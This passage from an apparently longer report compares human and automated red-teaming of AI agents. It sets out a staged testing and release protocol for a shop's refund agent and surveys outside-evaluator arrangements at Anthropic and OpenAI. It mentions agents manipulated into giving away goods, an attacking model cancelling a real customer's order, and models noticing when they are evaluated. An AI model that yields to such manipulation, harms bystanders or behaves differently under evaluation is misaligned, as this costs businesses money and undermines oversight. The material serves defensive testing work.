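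| Go, KataGo | Expected to score about 98% against the world's best player; a bot running it lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur | Too high against people who know the trick | Self-play rarely produced large rings | Strong that the flaw exists; one expert played most of the human games |
| Poker, Claudico | Its predecessor beat every rival program; it lost 91.6 mbb/hand to professionals | Too high | Rival programs shared its simplifications and did not adapt | Moderate; the loss was significant at 90% but not at 95% |
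| Poker, Libratus | Results against Claudico implied a win of about 10 to 30 mbb/hand; it won 147 | Too low | Professionals had exploited flaws in Claudico that Libratus lacked | Moderate; a clear win, but the program changed during the match |
| Language-model agents, customer service | Up to 77.8% success with simulated customers and 63.6% with people | Usually too high | Simulated customers were clearer and more cooperative | Strong for this test; one agent, with people playing assigned roles |
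| Language-model agents, security | A fixed attack broke none of 29 scenarios; human attackers together broke all of them | Too high | The fixed attack could not adapt, and many people tried each scenario | Strong that fixed attacks mislead; weak on how much human skill added |

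## Using varied human testers in deployment decisions

A developer who doubts that strength measured against machines will carry over to people needs evidence from people, and has to decide in advance what that evidence would change. A sensible order is to define who the system will interact with, use machines to search for flaws, have people try to reproduce and extend them, repair the flaws, retest with new people, and release in stages. Each step addresses a problem that came up in Go, poker or trials of agents. None of the developers discussed so far has reported following all the steps, so it is unclear how well the whole sequence works.

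Suppose the system is a shop's customer-service agent that can issue refunds.

### Who will be on the other side

The developer lists the kinds of people who will use the agent and estimates the share of each. For a shop, these might be honest customers, people who haggle and people who want free goods. The developer also records how often each group can try, whether its members can share what they learn, and how much they stand to gain.

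Developers can use sales records and fraud reports to find the share of people in some groups. The share of determined cheats is the hardest to estimate because it rises with the reward, so it is better given as a range than as a single figure. If the agent would be safe to release at one end of the range but not the other, the developer needs better data or a limit on how much a cheat can take.

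Before testing starts, the developer should also write down which results would block release, because a team close to its launch date can usually find a reason to discount a particular failure. For example, a team could dismiss the failure at Anthropic's shop, which journalists emptied, because the journalists were not typical customers, even though typical customers could have copied them.

### Machine search, then people

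Automated attackers should go first because they can make thousands of attempts overnight. Rerunning a fixed list of old attacks checks that known holes are still closed, while an adaptive attacker with many tries at each task looks for new ones.

Once a machine has found successful attacks, some human testers should get the full record and try to use it, while others get only the chat window that an ordinary customer would have. The informed testers show how much damage a trick would do once it leaked, and the uninformed ones show how likely people are to find a trick by themselves. The informed test is necessary because a person can't always carry out a machine's attack, as Pelrine found with the gift attack on KataGo.

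A weakness that people can't exploit by hand is less urgent to fix, but the developer should still fix it if customers can connect their own software to the agent.

Testers who are given attacks may leak them, and a public attack can spread quickly, as the ring attack in Go did. A developer can reduce this risk by showing each attack to only a few testers, running the tests on its own machines, and publishing details only after fixing the flaw. Some attacks also work on other developers' systems, so those developers may need a private warning before publication.

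The argument for relying on automated testing instead of human testers is stronger than it was in 2024, because GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, probably did better than the participants in a public competition. The argument is most convincing when testers can specify the attacker's goal and point of entry in advance. It is less convincing when attackers must find their own way in, as the government specialists did when they combined ordinary security flaws with an attack on an OpenAI agent. An automated attacker is also a poor substitute for honest customers, who can cause failures by being vague, impatient or mistaken.

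### Which differences between testers matter

Six differences between testers have some support from the earlier results.

| Difference | Evidence that it matters | Whom to recruit for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A professional Go player beat a program with an opening, and an amateur beat it with a ring | Fraud investigators, security testers and ordinary shoppers |
| Language | One agent succeeded with 51% of one American dialect group and 39% of another | People who write in every language and dialect the shop serves |
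| Motive | Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing its shop for deals, but journalists kept going | People who keep a share of whatever they extract |
| Persistence | A reporter needed more than 140 messages to get free goods | People with weeks to spend, as well as people with ten minutes |
| Access | An attacking program succeeded more often with a full description of the defence | Some people who know the agent's instructions and some who don't |
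| Familiarity | A grandmaster lost to a chess bot on the first day and later won the prize | Newcomers and regular users |

In Nasr and colleagues' competition, other participants broke about seven scenarios that the best individual did not, which is the clearest sign that different people find different failures. Some of that gap could be due to there being more of them.

The Go result in the table is a small but cleaner example. Pelrine and Ryan Li won by exploiting unrelated flaws in the same program, and a team of only ring specialists might never have tried Li's opening.

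None of these tests kept the number of attempts constant while changing the mix of testers, so they can't show how many extra failures variety finds. Variety should help when different groups find different flaws. Suppose one in 20 fraud investigators would find flaw A, and one in 20 customers who write in a second language would find flaw B. With 60 people from each group, the chance of finding both flaws is about 91%. With 120 investigators and no customers, the chance of finding A is over 99%, but they will miss B if investigators never write in the way that triggers it.

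Labels such as nationality may be a poor guide for recruiting testers. Seshadri and colleagues found clearer differences between dialects than between countries. How people write and what they want from the agent are probably better criteria.

A developer can also measure variety directly by having two teams test the same version separately and comparing the flaws they find. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and four of these are the same. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so if it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30, and 12 are still unknown. If both teams find eight of the same flaws, the same reasoning gives a total of 15 and only one unknown.

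This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. It will be too low if both teams find the same easy flaws, as they tend to, and too high if their skills are so different that their lists overlap less. The method is still useful as a warning, because two lists with almost nothing in common suggest that a third team would find more flaws.

Some tests can harm the testers. People who try to make a model produce abuse or instructions for violence have to read what it writes, and a prize for the worst output encourages them to read more. Developers can limit testers' hours, use software to screen the most disturbing material and let testers refuse topics. Tests on a live system can also hurt bystanders, as when GPT-Red cancelled another customer's order in OpenAI's office shop. Testing on a copy of the system with invented customers and no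 real money avoids this.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get an improper refund and all of them fail. If each attempt had probability p of success, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^300.

The 95% upper bound on the success rate p is about 1%, the value at which the chance of a clean test is 5%. A higher success rate would produce a clean test less than one time in 20. For n clean attempts, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

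If an agent faces 1,000 hostile attempts a day, a 1% bound on the success rate still allows up to ten successes a day on average. The table shows how many failed attacks, with no successes, the developer would need to observe to establish stricter bounds, and what those tests would cost at $10 per attempt.

| Highest acceptable average, at 1,000 hostile attempts a day | Clean attempts needed | Cost |
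|---|---|---|
| 10 successes a day | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 success a day | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 success a month | 90,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 success a year | 1.1 million | $11 million |

Human testing is therefore too expensive a way to prove that failures are very rare. Simulated conversations are far cheaper, so they should make up most of the tests. Human testing is better value for discovering kinds of failure that the machines missed, since finding one example can be enough to justify a repair.

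One success in 300 attempts also raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, or 16 successes a day. The developer can't repair the flaw that allowed it and then count the other 299 attempts as a test with no successes, because the repair changed the system.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten people who make 30 attempts each will repeat their own favourite ideas, so their 300 attempts contain less information than single attempts by 300 people. It is safer to count people than attempts. If none of the ten succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who could succeed within 30 attempts is 26%. If none of 300 people succeeds in 30 attempts each, the bound is 1%.

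The bound also fails if the testers don't resemble the attackers. Suppose skilled fraudsters make 20% of the hostile attempts in deployment and succeed 10% of the time, while everyone else always fails. The agent would then issue 20 bad refunds a day. A test with 300 unskilled people would produce no bad refunds and give an upper bound of ten a day.

Testing each group separately shows the gap. If four groups make 75 clean attempts each, the combined bound is 1%, but only for that mix. The bound for each group alone is about 3.9%, which is the safer figure if one group might later dominate.

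Testing before release can't account for what attackers learn later, however many attempts it includes, so the earlier bound applies only to people who don't yet know a trick that works. If someone finds one that works 80% of the time, and half of the 1,000 daily attempts come to use it, the agent will make 400 bad refunds a day.

### Repair and retest

After a repair, the developer should replay the old attacks, since a repair that doesn't stop them has failed. A system that passes this check may still be vulnerable to new attacks, as KataGo's defended versions were.

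The final test therefore needs people who have not seen the system. Earlier testers know where it used to be weak and may keep searching there, and their practice makes them unrepresentative of new customers. Some earlier testers should still examine the repair, because they understand the original flaw best. The developer should hold back part of each group for the last round, especially specialists, who are hard to replace.

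Repeated testing can produce a false pass. If testers' true success rate against the system is 1%, a round of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that no attempt succeeds. A developer who makes five useless repairs and retests after each one has about a 22% chance of getting at least one clean round. To keep the total risk near 5% over five rounds, each round would need about 460 clean attempts. The developer should also report every round, including failed ones.

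Human tests are hard to repeat exactly. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman added that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, and that changing the software around a model can change the result.

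The choice of testers seriously limits what a clean result shows, because another group might have broken the system. It matters much less for a failure. If a tester gets a $2,000 refund and the developer can repeat the attack, the flaw exists even if no other group would have found it. The developer should record the full conversation and the model's version, tools and instructions so that the attack can be repeated, then replay it several times, since many attacks work only sometimes.

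### What should block, limit or permit release

The decision depends on the cost of a failure as well as its probability. An upper estimate of the daily loss is

hostile attempts per day × upper bound on success × largest loss per success.

With 1,000 attempts a day, a bound of 1% and a maximum loss of $2,000, the estimate is $20,000 a day. If the shop caps automatic refunds at $50 and sends larger ones to a member of staff, the estimate falls to $500. Achieving the same reduction through testing would take 40 times as many clean attempts. The cap also still limits each loss if attackers learn a new trick, though the shop would then lose $50 more often.

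| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Anyone causes a loss on the blocking list, and the developer can repeat it | Block until repair and a clean retest with new people |
| A machine finds such an attack but people can't reproduce it | Block if attackers can use software; otherwise limit access and repair |
| People succeed, but each loss is small and reversible | Limit the agent's powers and release to a small group |
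| The test is clean, but an important group is missing | Exclude that group or its risky requests until people from it have tested the agent |
| The test is clean for every group, and the estimated loss is acceptable | Permit the next stage |

A failure rate that would be tolerable for refunds may be unacceptable for dangerous information. If a developer can accept only one failure in ten million attempts, then by the rule of three it needs 30 million attempts without a failure, which no human test will provide. Human testers can still stop such a release by finding one serious failure. If they find none, the developer would need other evidence to justify the release, such as proof that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that a separate control limits the harm.

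### Staged release and a stopping rule

A clean test should lead to a small release, because real customers bring motives and habits that no group of testers fully reproduces. Models can also notice when someone is evaluating them, a problem raised in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. Real customers help with this problem because their ordinary requests give fewer clues.

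The developer needs to set the stopping rule before launch. Any result on the blocking list should stop the agent immediately. For smaller losses, the rule can tolerate a few successes that may be due to chance. Suppose the shop accepts a rate of one success per 1,000 hostile attempts and stops the agent at the fourth success in any batch of 1,000. If the true rate is one per 1,000, about 2% of batches will trigger an unnecessary stop. If it has risen to 10 per 1,000, about 99% of batches will trigger a stop.

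These chances assume that the shop notices every success. If it notices only half, the chance of stopping at a true rate of 1% falls to about 73%. Staff should therefore check a random sample of refunds that looked normal, in addition to the suspicious ones.

Small releases also collect evidence slowly. If 1% of customers can use the agent, it may face only ten hostile attempts a day, so a batch of 1,000 would take 100 days. People looking for free goods may wait until a trick would pay more. A wider release with a low refund cap will attract more attempts at less risk, though the cap also reduces the motive to attack. Each increase in the cap should count as a new stage, because it can attract people who weren't interested before.

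If several unrelated accounts use the same trick, the shop has reason to stop even before the fourth success, because the repetition suggests that people are sharing it. The shop can then turn off automatic refunds and have staff handle requests while developers repair the agent.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators can see much more than earlier outside testers could, but most of them study the models and the companies' own evidence rather than stand in for the people who will use or attack a product.

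Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes reports that the team has six members. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

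The new terms improve on the previous ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a document that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months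 after that date, so the public could not have used it to question decisions about those models at the time.

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes another Anthropic arrangement, which is closer to the human testing discussed here and includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, so cost alone need not keep a leading developer from paying for varied testers.

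OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine their developers' control. Of the others, METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

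The fourth organisation is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so directors could learn of a finding about an unreleased model even if the public never did.

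These projects mostly examine what models do on their own. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, which is closer to red-teaming. But none of the four main tasks is to recruit a varied group of people to attack a product.

Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangements. The critics seem right about the current terms, since Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

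The companies also worry about leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they have discussed having staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The ban would protect secrets, but testers, unlike attackers, would then find it harder to take an attack that works on one company's model and try it on another's.

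### Where a test can stop a release

OpenAI makes its own deployment decisions, using evidence from outside testers. Since GPT-4, outside groups have tested early versions of its models before release, and OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. A tester's finding could stop a model at any of these reviews if the reviewers consider it serious enough.

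Some results have fixed consequences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the Astra model reached a threshold requiring stronger safeguards when OpenAI concluded that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. This limited how OpenAI could release the model but did not rule out release. A similar rule for human tests might block the next stage if testers find one repeatable universal jailbreak.

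OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for safety documentation earlier, before a company continues any major reinforcement-learning run. That would help with internal risks, since Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage during internal use, long before anyone tests the final version. But attacks by customers depend on the finished product's tools, permissions and prices, so testers still need to test the version that customers will use.

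The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models in addition to the company's own staff.

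According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise it must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code's text, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, connects testing to release more firmly than the companies' arrangements with evaluators do. A company must set its criteria for acceptable risk in a written framework and complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model. The code allows lighter checks during development, including automated tests, but they don't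 replace the full assessment.

Under the code, a finding by human testers can therefore block a release if the company judges that it makes the risk unacceptable by the company's own criteria. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's powers have also included requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

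The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests advanced models, but the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter note that the institute has no regulation to enforce. It can give a developer evidence of a failure, but it can't forbid the release.

The European code does not specify how varied the testers must be, and evaluators could meet its requirement for expertise without including any ordinary customers. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risks, and its chairs expected it to apply to about five to 15 companies. A shop that builds a refund agent on someone else's model is outside the chapter, so it has to decide for itself which failures would stop a release.
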